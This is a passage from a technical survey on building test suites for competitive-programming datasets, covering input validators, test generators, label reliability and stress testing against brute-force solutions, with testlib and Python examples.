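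| *CodeHacker*, ordinary problems | 99.0% | 76.3% | Removed illegal inputs |
| *CodeHacker*, problems with a special judge | 84.7% | 77.7% | Removed illegal inputs and used improved checkers |

The *CodeHacker* figures support Wang and colleagues' diagnosis. On problems that need no special judge, the old tests accept 99% of correct programs once the illegal inputs are removed. They also look weaker at catching wrong programs, which makes sense because an illegal input can crash a wrong program as easily as a correct one, and the crash then counts as a bug found. *CodeHacker* calls this a masking effect. When it measured the effect directly on CodeContests+, TNR fell only from 82.18% to 82.08%, but CodeContests+ had few illegal inputs to remove.

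The gap of more than 30 points between Zhou and colleagues and *CodeContests-O* is harder to explain. Dropping doubtful programs would raise the *CodeContests-O* figure somewhat, and so would using a checker, which that paper found to increase TPR on every dataset it tried. Whatever the reason for the gap, the TPRs of two suites are comparable only if the same team ran both suites on the same programs with the same checkers.

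### What the labels are worth

These rates assume that the labels are right, but the labels on human submissions come from official tests, which can miss bugs too. A program labeled "incorrect" has failed at least one of those tests, so that label is fairly reliable, except perhaps when the program's only failure was that it slightly exceeded the time limit. The label "correct" is less reliable, since Xie and colleagues found legal inputs that break 589 of 20,375 accepted AtCoder submissions (2.9%).

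Label errors of this size can't explain a TPR below 10%, so they don't affect the finding about the 4,000 broken problems. They do matter at high TPRs, because a perfect suite would score about 97% against labels like AtCoder's, and a suite could score higher only by missing real bugs.

Researchers therefore disagree about what a lower TPR means. Wang and colleagues take it primarily as a sign of faulty tests. *CodeHacker* argues that, if the inputs are legal and the checker is sound, a moderate drop means the new tests have exposed bugs in programs that were wrongly labelled correct. *CodeContests-O* treats the labels as correct and revises its generator when a program labelled correct fails. Xie and colleagues point out that this could mean changing a test that had found a real bug.

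When new tests reject a submission labelled as accepted, either the label or the tests may be wrong. Xie and colleagues began with 729 accepted submissions that repeatedly failed their new tests. They withdrew 140 of these (19%), mostly because a larger group of accepted programs agreed with the submission rather than the expected answer, and otherwise because the difference was only a floating-point rounding error. The labels were therefore wrong in about four out of five cases, and the new tests in the rest.

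*Klear-CodeTest* (2025) judges correctness without official verdicts. It pools the public tests, the CodeContests tests and its own new tests, and counts a program as correct if it passes all of them. Under that definition, every correct program passes any part of the pool, so any suite drawn from it should have a TPR of 100%. The paper reports 91.4%, so its figure is not a TPR in Wang and colleagues' sense and must reflect something else, perhaps precision or programs whose results changed when rerun.

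*AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark built from contest problems, reports a TPR and a TNR of 100% on all the submissions its team collected. This is a much higher standard than 0.9, but it covers only mistakes that someone has already made. If a suite rejects all of 100 randomly chosen wrong programs, its false acceptance rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), and that bound applies only to programs like those in the sample. A model in training may make different mistakes, and it generates millions of programs.

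## Input validators and tests that break the problem's own rules

Illegal inputs caused many of the false rejections in CodeContests. Validators are meant to keep such inputs out, and they can check an input as soon as it exists, because they need neither a submission nor an expected output.

The ordering problem has three kinds of constraint. Format covers the layout of the file, with two integers on each line, one space between them and nothing after the last edge. Range covers the size of each number, such as n between 1 and 200,000. Structure covers how the numbers relate to each other, and here the graph must have no cycles. A program can check format and range as it reads the input, but to check structure it usually has to read the whole input and then run an algorithm on it. Wang and colleagues have their language model list the constraints of all three kinds before it writes any validator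 code.

### A validator for the ordering problem

With testlib, a complete validator for the ordering problem is short:

```
#include "testlib.h"
#include <vector>
using namespace std;

int main(int argc, char* argv[]) {
    registerValidation(argc, argv);
    int n = inf.readInt(1, 200000, "n");
    inf.readSpace();
    int m = inf.readInt(0, 200000, "m");
    inf.readEoln();

    vector<vector<int>> after(n + 1);
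    vector<int> before(n + 1, 0);
    for (int i = 0; i < m; i++) {
        int u = inf.readInt(1, n, "u");
        inf.readSpace();
        int v = inf.readInt(1, n, "v");
        inf.readEoln();
        after[u].push_back(v);
        before[v]++;
    }
    inf.readEof();

    vector<int> ready;
    for (int v = 1; v <= n; v++)
        if (before[v] == 0) ready.push_back(v);
    for (int i = 0; i < (int)ready.size(); i++)
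        for (int v : after[ready[i]])
            if (--before[v] == 0) ready.push_back(v);
    ensuref((int)ready.size() == n, "The graph has a cycle");
}
```

Everything up to `readEof` checks format and range. The limits for u and v use the n just read, so an edge to vertex 5 fails in a graph with four vertices. If the file lists more than m edges, `readEof` fails because there is more data after the first m. If it lists fewer, `readInt` fails because there is no number left to read.

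The rest of the program checks that the graph has no cycles. `before[v]` counts the predecessors of v that the program has not yet processed, and a vertex joins `ready` when its count reaches zero. If there are no cycles, every vertex joins `ready`. A vertex on a cycle always has an unprocessed predecessor, so it never joins, and the final count of processed vertices is less than n.

In a tutorial on validators, Codeforces advises setters to name each variable, as in `"n"` above, because testlib then prints messages such as "Integer parameter [name=n] equals to 0, violates the range [1, 100]". Wang and colleagues send these messages to the language model that wrote the generator, and it revises the generator until every test passes. For problems with subtasks, `validator.group()` returns the name of the test's group, so a single validator can apply the limit of 1,000 vertices to one group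 and the full limit to another.

The tutorial's example checks only format and range, and Codeforces says that in such a simple program "it is very difficult to write something incorrect". Structural rules are harder to check. For example, the cycle check above uses the same algorithm that the reference solution uses to find an order.

### What one illegal test does

Suppose the validator is missing, and this input gets into the suite:

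```
3 2
1 2
2 1
```

Vertices 1 and 2 form a cycle, and vertex 3 has no edges. Three programs that are correct on every legal input behave differently here:

| Correct program | What happens | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a queue of vertices with no unprinted predecessors | Only vertex 3 ever enters the queue | 3 |
| Searches depth-first and prints vertices in reverse order of finishing | Goes from 1 to 2, finds 1 already visited, and finishes 2, then 1, then 3 | 3 1 2 |
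| Calls `graphlib`, Python's standard module for this task | The module raises an error | None |

The depth-first program fails if the dataset stores "3" as the answer, the queue program fails if it stores "3 1 2", and the Python program fails either way. A sound custom checker rejects every output, because "3" leaves out two vertices and "3 1 2" puts vertex 1 before vertex 2 despite the edge 2→1. This one file is enough to deny a correct program its reward, even if the other 99 tests are perfect.

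Altering legal inputs, as DeepMind did for CodeContests, can easily produce inputs like this by accident. In the four-vertex sample, changing the edge 3→4 to 3→1 creates the cycle 1→3→1 but keeps the format and all the ranges valid. Wang and colleagues attribute the illegal tests to this method, because random changes often break complex rules.

Comparing the outputs of several correct solutions does not reliably expose an invalid test. If all the solutions use a queue, they all print "3".

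### Illegal tests in contests and datasets

Careful human setters have made the same mistake. At the 2000 ICPC World Finals, contestants working on Problem F could assume that the graph was strongly connected, meaning a path led from every vertex to every other. The test data apparently broke this rule. According to *Problem F* (Poucher, 2000), an email from the contest's director to the coaches, two judges had solved the problem in three languages and a third had looked through the data during the contest, but these checks missed the error. ICPC's *The 24th ACM International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (2000) adds that the defect did not affect programs more general than the statement required. The judges' programs were probably of that kind, which would explain why they all passed.

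Teams that had relied on the rule had correct programs rejected, and those that kept working on Problem F instead of other problems lost the most. After the contest, the organizers rebuilt the contest machines from archives, corrected the data, rejudged the problem and gave each team the better of its two rankings. A validator could have found the error with two graph searches, one along the edges and one against them.

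Codeforces and Wang and colleagues both cite a faulty test at the 2007 World Finals as a reason to write validators. The test was in Problem J.

Illegal tests are far more common in training datasets. Wang and colleagues ran their validators on all 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, and only 0.79 million, or 67.1%, passed. *CodeHacker* repeated the measurement on its 2,000 problems, using its refined validators:

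| Dataset | Legal tests | How the inputs were made |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.41% | Mostly by altering existing inputs |
| TACO | 81.84% | GPT-4 wrote new inputs |
| HardTests | 97.32% | A model wrote generators and validators |
| CodeContests+ | 99.66% | A model wrote generators and validators |

The two figures for CodeContests differ by about four points, which is unsurprising because they cover different problems with different validators. The gap between datasets with and without validators is larger. TACO relied on agreement between correct programs, and 18% of its tests were still illegal.

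The same average can reflect very different distributions of illegal tests. If each of the 2,000 problems had 100 tests, a rate of 99.66% would leave 680 illegal ones. They could fill the whole suites of about seven problems, or they could appear singly in 680 problems, about a third of the total, and cause false rejections in each. Illegal tests are more likely to be concentrated in a few problems when a validator has missed a rule, since the generator may then break that rule repeatedly.

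### The masking effect

The cyclic input above also illustrates the masking effect. The program that prints 1, 2, …, n outputs 1 2 3 on this input, which matches neither stored answer, so the suite rejects the program. If no legal test catches this program, it passes once a validator removes the cyclic input, and TNR falls.

*CodeHacker* measured a TNR drop of 0.1 percentage points on the 1,000 CodeContests+ problems in its sample that needed a special judge, which means that about one wrong program in 1,000 had failed only because of an illegal input. On the same problems, TPR rose from 95.34% to 95.50%, so about 1.6 correct programs per 1,000 had been failing for the same reason. The lower TNR is more accurate. The cyclic input doesn't distinguish the program that ignores the edges from correct programs, because both fail on it. Adding a legal graph with an edge from 2 to 1 would catch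 the same wrong program without failing correct ones.

Removing illegal tests sometimes changes no verdicts. After a contest, the University of Waterloo withdrew five inputs for one problem because they broke the problem's specification, then retested all the submissions. Every verdict stayed the same, because each submission that had failed on an illegal input also failed in the same way on a legal one.

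### Validators that are too loose or too strict

A validator that is too loose lets illegal tests into the suite, and correct programs can fail on them. One that is too strict rejects legal tests, so wrong programs that only those tests would have caught can pass.

*CodeHacker* found both errors in CodeContests+. In one Codeforces problem about memory, each block has size 2^b, with b between 0 and 29. The validator required b to be at least 1, so no test could contain a block of size 1, and a program that mishandled such blocks might pass. Wang and colleagues' feedback loop makes this kind of error worse, because a generator that correctly produced b = 0 would receive an error message and stop producing it.

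The loose validator was for a problem about a party with at most 2,000 people and at most 100,000 pairs of friends. It did not enforce the second limit and accepted up to 1,999,000 pairs, the most that 2,000 people can form. A program fast enough for 100,000 pairs could exceed the time limit on a test twenty times larger.

Small details of the tools can also cause errors. Testlib lets a setter describe the allowed text with a pattern, but it matches patterns greedily. The pattern `[0-9]?1`, an optional digit followed by a 1, does not match "1" because the optional part uses up the only character, so a validator with that pattern rejects a legal input.

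### Checking the validator

The simplest check is to run the validator on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which should be legal. Wang and colleagues do this for every problem. If the validator rejects a sample, crashes or fails to compile, the model gets the sample and the error message and tries again. They report that this detects most of the model's errors.

But samples are legal inputs, so they can only expose a validator that is too strict, and only if a sample contains something it wrongly rejects. A validator for the ordering problem would accept the four-vertex sample even if it had no cycle check or wrongly required at least one edge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to catch a constraint the model missed, so a small number of illegal tests get through.

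The validator that they print as a demonstration has gaps of this sort. It checks input for a problem with up to 35 maps, each containing countries drawn as polygons that must not overlap. The program is about 200 lines long and checks many things, including whether any polygon crosses itself, but it never counts the maps, so it would accept a file with 36. It looks for overlap by testing whether a corner of one polygon lies strictly inside another or whether two edges cross. Two identical squares meet neither condition, so the validator would accept them even though they overlap completely.

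Zhou and colleagues also test validators on illegal inputs. In AutoCode, a language model writes 40 small inputs, of which 10 are legal and 30 are illegal but would become legal with a minor change. The cyclic input above would be one of the 30, because changing its last line to "2 3" makes it legal. The model also writes three validators, and AutoCode keeps the one that classifies the most inputs correctly.

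The selection step can reject a candidate validator that omits the cycle check, provided that another candidate includes it and at least one of the 30 illegal inputs has a cycle. If the model misreads the statement the same way every time, the 40 inputs and all three validators will share the mistake. The measured benefit is small. When Zhou and colleagues removed the selection step for validators, false rejections rose from 1.2% to 1.3% on their 720 recent Codeforces problems, well within the margin of error of 0.3 points. They argue that the step mainly helps weaker models, and that even 0.1 points matters because the gain comes from the problems whose tests are hardest to make.

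*CodeHacker* goes further by letting the model read the validator's code and look for a flaw. It does this in two ways:

- In a bypass attack, the model writes an illegal input that it expects the validator to accept. For the ordering problem this could be a graph with a cycle, or one with 200,001 edges.
- In a rejection attack, the model writes an unusual but legal input that it expects the validator to refuse, such as one vertex and no edges.

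If either attack succeeds, the model receives the input that the validator misjudged and rewrites the validator. The attacks then begin again. The loop ends after a fixed number of consecutive rounds in which neither attack succeeds. Attacks aimed at a specific validator's code are more likely to find a flaw than inputs written in advance, like AutoCode's.

The loop still depends on the model to know which inputs are legal. If the model mistakes a legal input for an illegal one, a correct validator will appear to have failed, and the "repair" will make that validator too strict. For its benchmark, *CodeHacker* therefore manually reviewed every validator the process had changed. The repairs matter a lot for individual problems like the two above, but on average they exposed only 0.34% of CodeContests+ tests as illegal. Most of the improvement over CodeContests came from having a validator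 at all.

### Rules that are hard to check

Some rules are too hard for an ordinary validator to check. *CodeHacker* gives the example of a statement that guarantees a Hamiltonian path, which is a path that visits every vertex exactly once. Deciding whether a graph has one is NP-complete, and exact methods are far too slow on some large graphs. The usual solution is to have the generator draw a path through all the vertices first and then add random edges. A correct generator of this kind makes only legal graphs, but if it has a bug, there is no independent check to catch the illegal ones.

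*CodeHacker* used human experts when the model couldn't write a correct validator or checker. This happened in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly for problems with a Codeforces difficulty rating above 2000. That is manageable for 2,000 problems, but at the same rate, experts would have to work on up to about 580 of the 11,690 problems in CodeContests+.

Statements often also guarantee that an answer exists, and a validator may have to solve much of the problem to check this. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the input gives three integers X, Y and K, and the task is to find two perpendicular segments, each at least K long, with integer coordinates inside a box of width X and height Y. For X = Y = 4, K = 5 is legal because the two diagonals are perpendicular and about 5.66 long, but K = 6 is illegal because no segment in the box is that long.

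The validator should accept an input only if K² ≤ 2·min(X, Y)². In any pair of perpendicular segments, one is at least as tall as it is wide, so its length is at most √2 times the height of the box. The same argument with widths covers a tall box. A model might instead compare K only with the diagonal of the box, which gives the right result for both inputs but fails for X = 10, Y = 4 and K = 6. The diagonal is about 10.8, so the validator would accept the input, although no answer exists because one of the segments can be at most 4√2, or about 5.66, long. Knowing the correct condition practically solves the problem, since the diagonals of the largest square that fits in the box are an answer whenever one exists.

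Other rules are missing from the statement. Wang and colleagues dropped problems that gave no data ranges, but smaller gaps are harder to notice. The ordering problem's statement does not specify whether the same edge can appear twice, and the validator above allows it. A program might count a predecessor for every line it reads but store each vertex's outgoing edges as a set, which discards duplicates. If the edge 1→2 appears twice, the program gives vertex 2 two predecessors, removes only one of them and never prints the vertex.

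A strict reading of the statement permits repeated edges, so the program is wrong. But if the official tests never repeated an edge, the judge will have accepted the program, and the dataset will label it correct. Setters can avoid this by stating whether edges may repeat. People who rebuild the tests later have to guess what the setters intended. They can run the accepted submissions on an input with a repeated edge, and if many fail, the official tests probably never contained one. Forbidding repeated edges in the validator is then the safer choice for training, although the tests will never catch programs that mishandle them.

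## Test generators and the range of inputs they cover

Validators only reject invalid inputs, so problem setters type a few small tests by hand and write generators for the rest. The generator below makes inputs for the ordering problem. It improves on the earlier `dag` program and takes named options, the style Wang and colleagues ask their model to use.

```
#include "testlib.h"
#include <numeric>
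#include <vector>
using namespace std;

int main(int argc, char* argv[]) {
    registerGen(argc, argv, 1);
    int n = opt<int>("n");
    int m = opt<int>("m");
    string type = opt<string>("type", "random");

    vector<int> order(n);
    iota(order.begin(), order.end(), 1);
    shuffle(order.begin(), order.end());

    printf("%d %d\n", n, m);
    for (int i = 0; i < m; i++) {
        int a = i, b = i + 1;
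        if (type == "random") {
            a = rnd.next(0, n - 2);
            b = rnd.next(a + 1, n - 1);
        }
        printf("%d %d\n", order[a], order[b]);
    }
}
```

The generator shuffles the vertices, then draws each edge from an earlier position in the shuffled order to a later one, so it can't create a cycle. About half the edges run from a higher-numbered vertex to a lower-numbered one, which catches a solution that always prints 1, 2, …, n. The option `-type chain`, which needs m = n − 1, links all the vertices in a single line.

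The command `dag -n 200000 -m 200000` produces a file of about 2.6 megabytes, too large to type by hand. Because testlib takes the random seed from the command, Wang and colleagues can get a different test of the same kind by adding a label to the end, which changes the seed but is otherwise ignored by the generator.

Generators usually have to build a legal input step by step, because random numbers rarely form one. He et al. teach this to their model with examples. In one, the input is a list whose i-th number is the sum of the numbers in a hidden permutation that come before its i-th number and are smaller than it. A random list almost never matches any permutation, so the generator draws a permutation first and calculates the list from it. He et al. also forbid loops that keep drawing until a constraint holds, because such loops may never finish.

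### Mutation, direct writing and generator programs

DeepMind's Li and colleagues had no generators for CodeContests, so they mutated the inputs they had scraped. They flipped bits in binary inputs, raised or lowered integers, and swapped or changed characters in strings. For each problem, they stopped after 200 new tests or 10 hours of CPU time. They fell short of 200 tests for 6.3% of problems because the input formats were too complex.

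The four-vertex sample file holds ten numbers, so a mutation that raises or lowers one of them by 1 has 20 possible results. Eleven are illegal. For example, lowering n to 3 leaves edges to a vertex that no longer exists, and changing the edge 1→2 to 2→2 creates a cycle. The other nine are legal, but none has more than five vertices, and every edge still runs from a lower-numbered vertex to a higher-numbered one. The program that ignores the edges and the one that is too slow therefore both pass all nine.

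In DeepMind's own check, adding tests and removing poorly tested problems cut the share of accepted programs that gave wrong answers from 62% to 4%. The share that was either wrong or too slow fell only from 88% to 46%, probably because small inputs stay small when a test generator alters them.

Better mutation tools can still produce many illegal inputs. He et al. tried AFL++, which software testers use to find crashes by feeding programs unexpected inputs. On 53 programs, its tests had a recall of 30%, compared with 87% for their own tests. They attribute the low recall to the many illegal inputs. A validator could remove these, but it could not make the remaining inputs larger or more varied.

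For TACO, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write inputs directly. A model can follow constraints in the problem statement, such as that a graph has no cycles, but it still makes mistakes, and about a fifth of TACO's tests were illegal. Length is a more basic limit, since, as Wang and colleagues point out, a model can't write out a graph with a million vertices. Direct writing produces only some of the tests by He and colleagues, who cap these at 300 characters, enough for about fifty edges in the ordering problem.

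Models also tend to write much smaller test inputs than they could. He et al. examined AceCoder, an earlier system in which a model writes inputs and outputs together, on a problem that allows up to 100,000 main dishes and 100,000 side dishes. AceCoder's 16 tests had at most five of each. He et al. suggest that the model keeps to cases it can answer with confidence, and that AceCoder's filter removes longer tests because they are more likely to contain errors.

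TACO aimed for 200 tests per problem because DeepMind had reported a 4% false positive rate with slightly more than 200. But DeepMind also warned that a high average number of tests doesn't guarantee thorough testing, since some tests may examine similar cases. For example, 200 tests on five-vertex graphs would not catch a program that is too slow only on large graphs.

When a model writes a generator instead of writing tests directly, the size of the input no longer depends on how much text the model can produce. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on CodeContests problems. The model was given the documentation of CYaRon, a Python library for making olympiad test data. Correct solutions passed 87.9% of the time on tests from the generators and 77.4% on tests the model wrote directly. The generators also produced more tests, 18.3 per problem against 13.6. Wu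 and colleagues say they meant the comparison only for their own pipeline, and it doesn't cover stronger systems.

A mistake in a generator can spoil every test it makes, unlike a mistake in a typed input, which spoils only one. A generator that produces only legal inputs can also miss a whole class of them, as the first version of `dag` did.

### What a good suite contains

For the ordering problem, four kinds of input catch quite different programs:

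| Kind of input | Example | A program it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Every small case | All 572 acyclic graphs with at most four vertices | Prints 1, 2, …, n whatever the edges |
| Random cases | 200,000 vertices and 200,000 random edges | Rescans all the edges before printing each vertex |
| Extreme values | One vertex and no edges | Tries to read an edge that isn't there |
| Special structures | A chain of 200,000 vertices | Searches depth-first in Python with a function that calls itself |

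The count of 572 excludes repeated edges and ignores the order in which the file lists the edges. There is one graph with a single vertex, 3 with two, 25 with three and 543 with four. Five vertices add 29,281 more, so exhaustive testing is practical only for very small graphs. But many logic mistakes show up on tiny inputs, and an exhaustive suite includes every input of that size. Zhou and colleagues recommend this method for problems with small limits and for those that put many cases in one file, as Codeforces problems often do.

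Extreme values need their own generator commands. A generator that picks n uniformly at random between 1 and 200,000 produces n = 1 once in 200,000 runs on average, so a suite of 100 such tests has about a 0.05% chance of including it.

The chain is a similar case. In a random graph of the size shown in the table, the longest path has a few dozen edges at most, so a function that recurses along each path never goes deep. On the chain, it could need 200,000 nested calls, and Python's default limit is about 1,000. Other structures are designed to make particular algorithms slow.

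A suite must also balance the answers. Suppose the problem allowed cycles and only asked whether a valid order exists. Random graphs with several edges per vertex almost always contain a cycle, so a program that always prints "No" would pass nearly any number of random tests. DeepMind guarded against this, though only in its validation and test sets, by keeping only problems with at least five tests and at least two different outputs. One "Yes" test is enough to catch a program that ignores its input, but not one that handles only the simplest "Yes" cases.

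Testers of ordinary software often measure line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark for verifiable code, uses random and adversarial generators and reports 99.60% line coverage with an average of 246.4 tests per problem. The tests therefore execute nearly all of the reference code, but this is weaker evidence that they catch wrong programs. For example, the four-vertex sample alone executes every line of the program that prints 1, 2, …, n. Line coverage is also a poor measure of input size, because a loop executes the same lines however many times it runs.

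### The four kinds of input in HardTests

He and colleagues' pipeline uses four kinds of input, which GPT-4o either writes or writes programs for:

- Direct inputs (LLMGen): the model writes 10 small inputs that resemble the samples.
- Range-based inputs (RPGen): the model writes a function that returns a random input within the limits, and the pipeline runs it 20 times.
- Stratified inputs (SPGen): if the answers fall into categories such as "Yes" and "No", the model writes a function for each category, which the pipeline runs 10 times. These replace the range-based inputs.
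- Hacking inputs (HackGen): the model describes flawed solutions, such as a brute-force search or one that forgets a corner case. It then writes a function for each situation in which they would fail, and the pipeline runs each function 10 times.

The hacking inputs target mistakes that the model predicts, rather than any real submission. The instructions exclude inputs that are merely large, because the range-based functions already supply those.

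One of their printed examples shows why the kinds of input should be used together. The problem gives two numbers, n and m, and asks how many multiplications by 2 or 3 turn n into m, or −1 if this is impossible. The model's function for the "impossible" category always chooses an m that is not a multiple of n. An incorrect program could check whether m is a multiple of n, count the factors of 2 and 3 in m/n, and ignore whatever is left. For n = 1 and m = 5, it would print 0 instead of −1. This program would pass all the direct and stratified inputs in the example, even though their answers are balanced. It would almost certainly fail the hacking inputs, which the model generated to catch slow searches and which pair an n of at most 5 with an m of at least 400 million.

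He and colleagues measured what each kind adds by judging programs generated by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, first with part of the suite and then with all of it. The table shows percent precision at four difficulty levels, with averages in the last two columns.

| Inputs used | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
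| Direct only | 88.28 | 44.42 | 29.02 | 7.97 | 42.42 | 92.28 |
| Plus range-based or stratified | 94.97 | 53.18 | 62.80 | 47.73 | 64.67 | 92.01 |
| Plus hacking | 95.17 | 94.95 | 70.83 | 55.88 | 79.21 | 91.69 |

Recall falls by only 0.59 points, so the extra tests reject few correct programs. Precision hardly changes on the easiest problems, where small tests are nearly enough. The range-based and stratified inputs matter most on the hardest problems. The hacking inputs matter most at level 2, almost entirely because of the Codeforces problems. The average weights each level equally, but the figures for the highest level are rough. The model seems to have written only about 20 correct programs at that level, since recall there was 95% in all three rows and 90% or 100% for the older datasets.

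Two AtCoder problems show how range-based and hacking inputs catch slow programs that other inputs miss. In the first, a program adds up the products of all pairs in a list of up to 200,000 numbers, one pair at a time. It passed the direct inputs but failed the range-based ones, which are much longer. In the second, a program tries every starting square in a row and walks right until the next square is higher. Random heights stop each walk almost at once, so the program passed the range-based inputs too. It failed on a hacking input with 100,000 steadily falling heights.

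The hacking inputs help less with programs written by stronger models or by people. They raised average precision by 14.5 points for programs from the 7-billion-parameter model, 8.4 for those from a 14-billion-parameter model, 2.0 for those from GPT-4o and 2.3 for human submissions.

This ablation changes both the number and the kind of tests, since the direct inputs make up at most 10 of about 39 tests per problem. Another experiment by He and colleagues suggests that the kind matters more. They removed 60% of the tests at random on 500 AtCoder problems, which still leaves some tests of most kinds, and precision fell by 5.94 points. In the ablation, keeping only the direct inputs lowered precision on AtCoder problems by 13 points for GPT-4o and 30 for the smallest model.

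### Strategies in AutoCode and commands in CodeContests+

AutoCode divides the work differently. Zhou and colleagues have a model write generators for three strategies:

- Exhaustive inputs run through small cases.
- Random and extreme inputs are large, and include values meant to cause integer overflow, rounding errors or reads beyond the end of an array. This group also includes inputs designed to defeat common greedy methods.
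- Inputs for slow programs have structures that force certain algorithms to do as much work as possible.

AutoCode pools the results, drops illegal inputs and duplicates, and sorts the rest into groups by size, structure and difficulty. It then samples the final suite from these groups, so a generator that produces hundreds of similar files can't crowd out the others.

Zhou and colleagues tested the strategies on 720 recent Codeforces problems with 33 model-written programs each, removing one strategy at a time. The full system accepted 1.3% of the wrong programs. That rose to 1.7% without the exhaustive inputs, 1.6% without the random and extreme ones, and 1.4% without the inputs meant to catch slow programs. These differences are small, given margins of error of 0.2 points. Because a quarter of the programs were correct, removing the exhaustive inputs lowers precision only from about 96%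 to 95%.

This doesn't contradict the much larger effect in HardTests. The HardTests baseline had only small inputs, while AutoCode always kept two strategies, each of which probably catches much of what the missing one would have caught. Zhou and colleagues also built these tests with GPT-5, a much stronger model than GPT-4o.

In CodeContests+, the model works without a fixed list of strategies. It summarizes the constraints, lists mistakes that contestants might make, and writes a single generator with options. It also writes about 20 commands to run the generator, which should cover small to large sizes and all the special types.

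In Wang and colleagues' example, a garden has up to 200 squares, each with 1 to 1,000 flowers. The task is to connect up to seven important squares with concrete while destroying as few flowers as possible. The generator's `type` option has six values. Of the 20 commands that run it, seven use random gardens, eleven place the important squares in corners, lines or blocks, and two fill every square with the smallest or the largest number of flowers. Six of the 20 use gardens of the maximum size.

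Tests made this way can be stronger than the official ones. For another problem, Wang and colleagues show a submission that Codeforces had accepted but that prints 2 instead of the correct answer, 3, on one of their generated inputs.

### What more tests of the same kind add

The five releases of CodeContests+, 1x to 5x, contain 25, 44, 62, 80 and 98 tests per problem on average. Rerunning the generator commands with new seeds adds only about 18 tests each time, probably because some commands produce the same file whatever the seed.

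The 1x release increased the number of problems that pass Wang and colleagues' 0.9 filter by over 80%. The 5x release has four times as many tests and increased the number by nearly 100% over the same baseline, so the extra tests added at most about a tenth more usable problems.

*CodeContests-O* measured a similarly modest rise in TNR between these releases. The additional tests caught only about a quarter of the wrong programs that had passed the smallest release, so most of the rest probably fail on very few or none of the generator's inputs.

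In the garden problem, for example, a new seed changes the flowers and sometimes the positions of the important squares, but not the garden's size or type. The command that puts 1,000 flowers on every square uses a 5 by 5 garden, so the tests can't reach the largest totals the limits allow without a new command. No type produces a maze, where a long, winding path of squares with few flowers runs between squares with many, so adding one would require a new type. A program that updates its distances a fixed number of times, enough for short paths, could pass all the random gardens and fail on a maze.

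More seeds are still worth using when the extra tests take little time to run. He and colleagues report that judging one program on their tests takes 5.1 seconds of processor time on average, which they consider negligible compared with the computation needed to run and update the model. Wang and colleagues suggest using fewer tests in training, to save time, and more in benchmarks.

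## Expected outputs and stress testing against brute-force solutions

A generator and a validator provide legal inputs, but each test also needs the right output. People can work out a few small answers by hand, but for a graph with 200,000 vertices the output has to come from a program, which may have a bug. Setters can compare that program with other people's solutions, while dataset builders have to find or generate such solutions.

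### Stress testing

A simpler problem than the ordering one shows the method. The input is a list of up to 100,000 whole numbers between −10⁹ and 10⁹, and the task is to print the largest sum of a non-empty stretch of consecutive numbers. For 2, −3, 4, −1, 2 the answer is 5, from the last three numbers. This Python script contains a fast candidate, a brute-force solution and a loop that compares them:

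```
import itertools

def candidate(a):
    best = current = 0
    for x in a:
        current = max(current + x, x)
        best = max(best, current)
    return best

def brute(a):
    n = len(a)
    return max(sum(a[i:j]) for i in range(n)
                           for j in range(i + 1, n + 1))

for n in range(1, 6):
    for a in itertools.product(range(-2, 3), repeat=n):
        if candidate(a) != brute(a):
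            print(a, candidate(a), brute(a))
```

The candidate reads the list once. At each number it calculates the largest sum of a stretch ending there, and `best` keeps the largest sum so far. But `best` wrongly starts at 0, the sum of an empty stretch, so the program prints 0 whenever all the numbers are negative. The brute-force solution adds up every stretch and takes the largest sum, exactly as the statement describes. It is slow, but there is little in it to get wrong.

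Stress testing usually draws small inputs at random, runs both programs on each one, and keeps the smallest input on which their outputs differ. Somebody has to find the bug from that input, which is much easier with a list containing only −1 than with a list of fifty numbers. Here the inputs are so small that the script can try every one, shortest first, instead of sampling. Its first line of output shows that for the single number −2 the candidate gives 0 and the brute force gives −2.

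| Length | Lists with values from −2 to 2 | Lists that expose the bug | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 2 | 25 | 4 | 16% |
| 3 | 125 | 8 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 625 | 16 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 32 | 1.0% |
| Total | 3,905 | 62 | 1.6% |

The bug shows only if every number is negative, so each extra number makes it harder to find. A random tester that picks a length from 1 to 5 and then the values would hit it on about 13% of tries, and all 50 tries in a batch would miss it less than once in a thousand batches. A random list of 100,000 numbers from the same range exposes it with probability 0.4 to the power of 100,000, a decimal that starts with nearly 40,000 zeros, so adding more large random tests does not help.

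Small inputs can also miss bugs. The sums in the table never exceed 10, so they can't reveal a program that stores sums in 32-bit integers, which hold at most about 2.1 billion. Larger values may not reveal it either if the brute force has the same limit. For example, if the candidate and the brute force are both in C++ with 32-bit integers and the input is 10⁹ three times, the sum of all three wraps around to a negative number on most machines. Both programs then print 2,000,000,000, although the answer is 3,000,000,000. A brute force in Python, whose integers have no size limit, would print the correct answer.

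The brute force above is also too slow to produce expected outputs for the largest tests. On 100,000 numbers it needs about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ additions, or nearly two days at a billion per second. The usual compromise is to check a fast solution against the brute force on small inputs and then trust the fast one on large inputs, even though bugs such as overflow are most likely there.

### Expected outputs from human solutions

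Most scraped problems come with accepted submissions, and the simplest way to get a test's expected output is to run one of them on the test input. *rStar-Coder* (2025), a dataset paper from Microsoft Research Asia, does this for its 37,754 human-written problems, assuming the human solution is correct.

That assumption is usually right, but it is least reliable on inputs that the official tests lacked, which a rebuilt suite is meant to include. Accepted submissions can fail on legal inputs, as Xie and colleagues found on AtCoder. Suppose the official tests for the maximum-sum problem contained no all-negative list. The judge would have accepted the candidate above, and a dataset might choose it as the reference solution. When the dataset's generator then produces the list −2, −1, the expected output becomes 0 instead of −1, so every correct program fails the suite and programs with the bug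 pass it.

He et al. collect up to eight human solutions per problem, preferring those from more reliable sources, and run them all on every generated input. If two solutions give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, the outputs they agree on become the expected ones. "Equivalent" usually means identical text, but 25.4% of the problems need a special function to compare answers, which the next section covers. The method also requires human solutions, which only 68% of the collected problems had.

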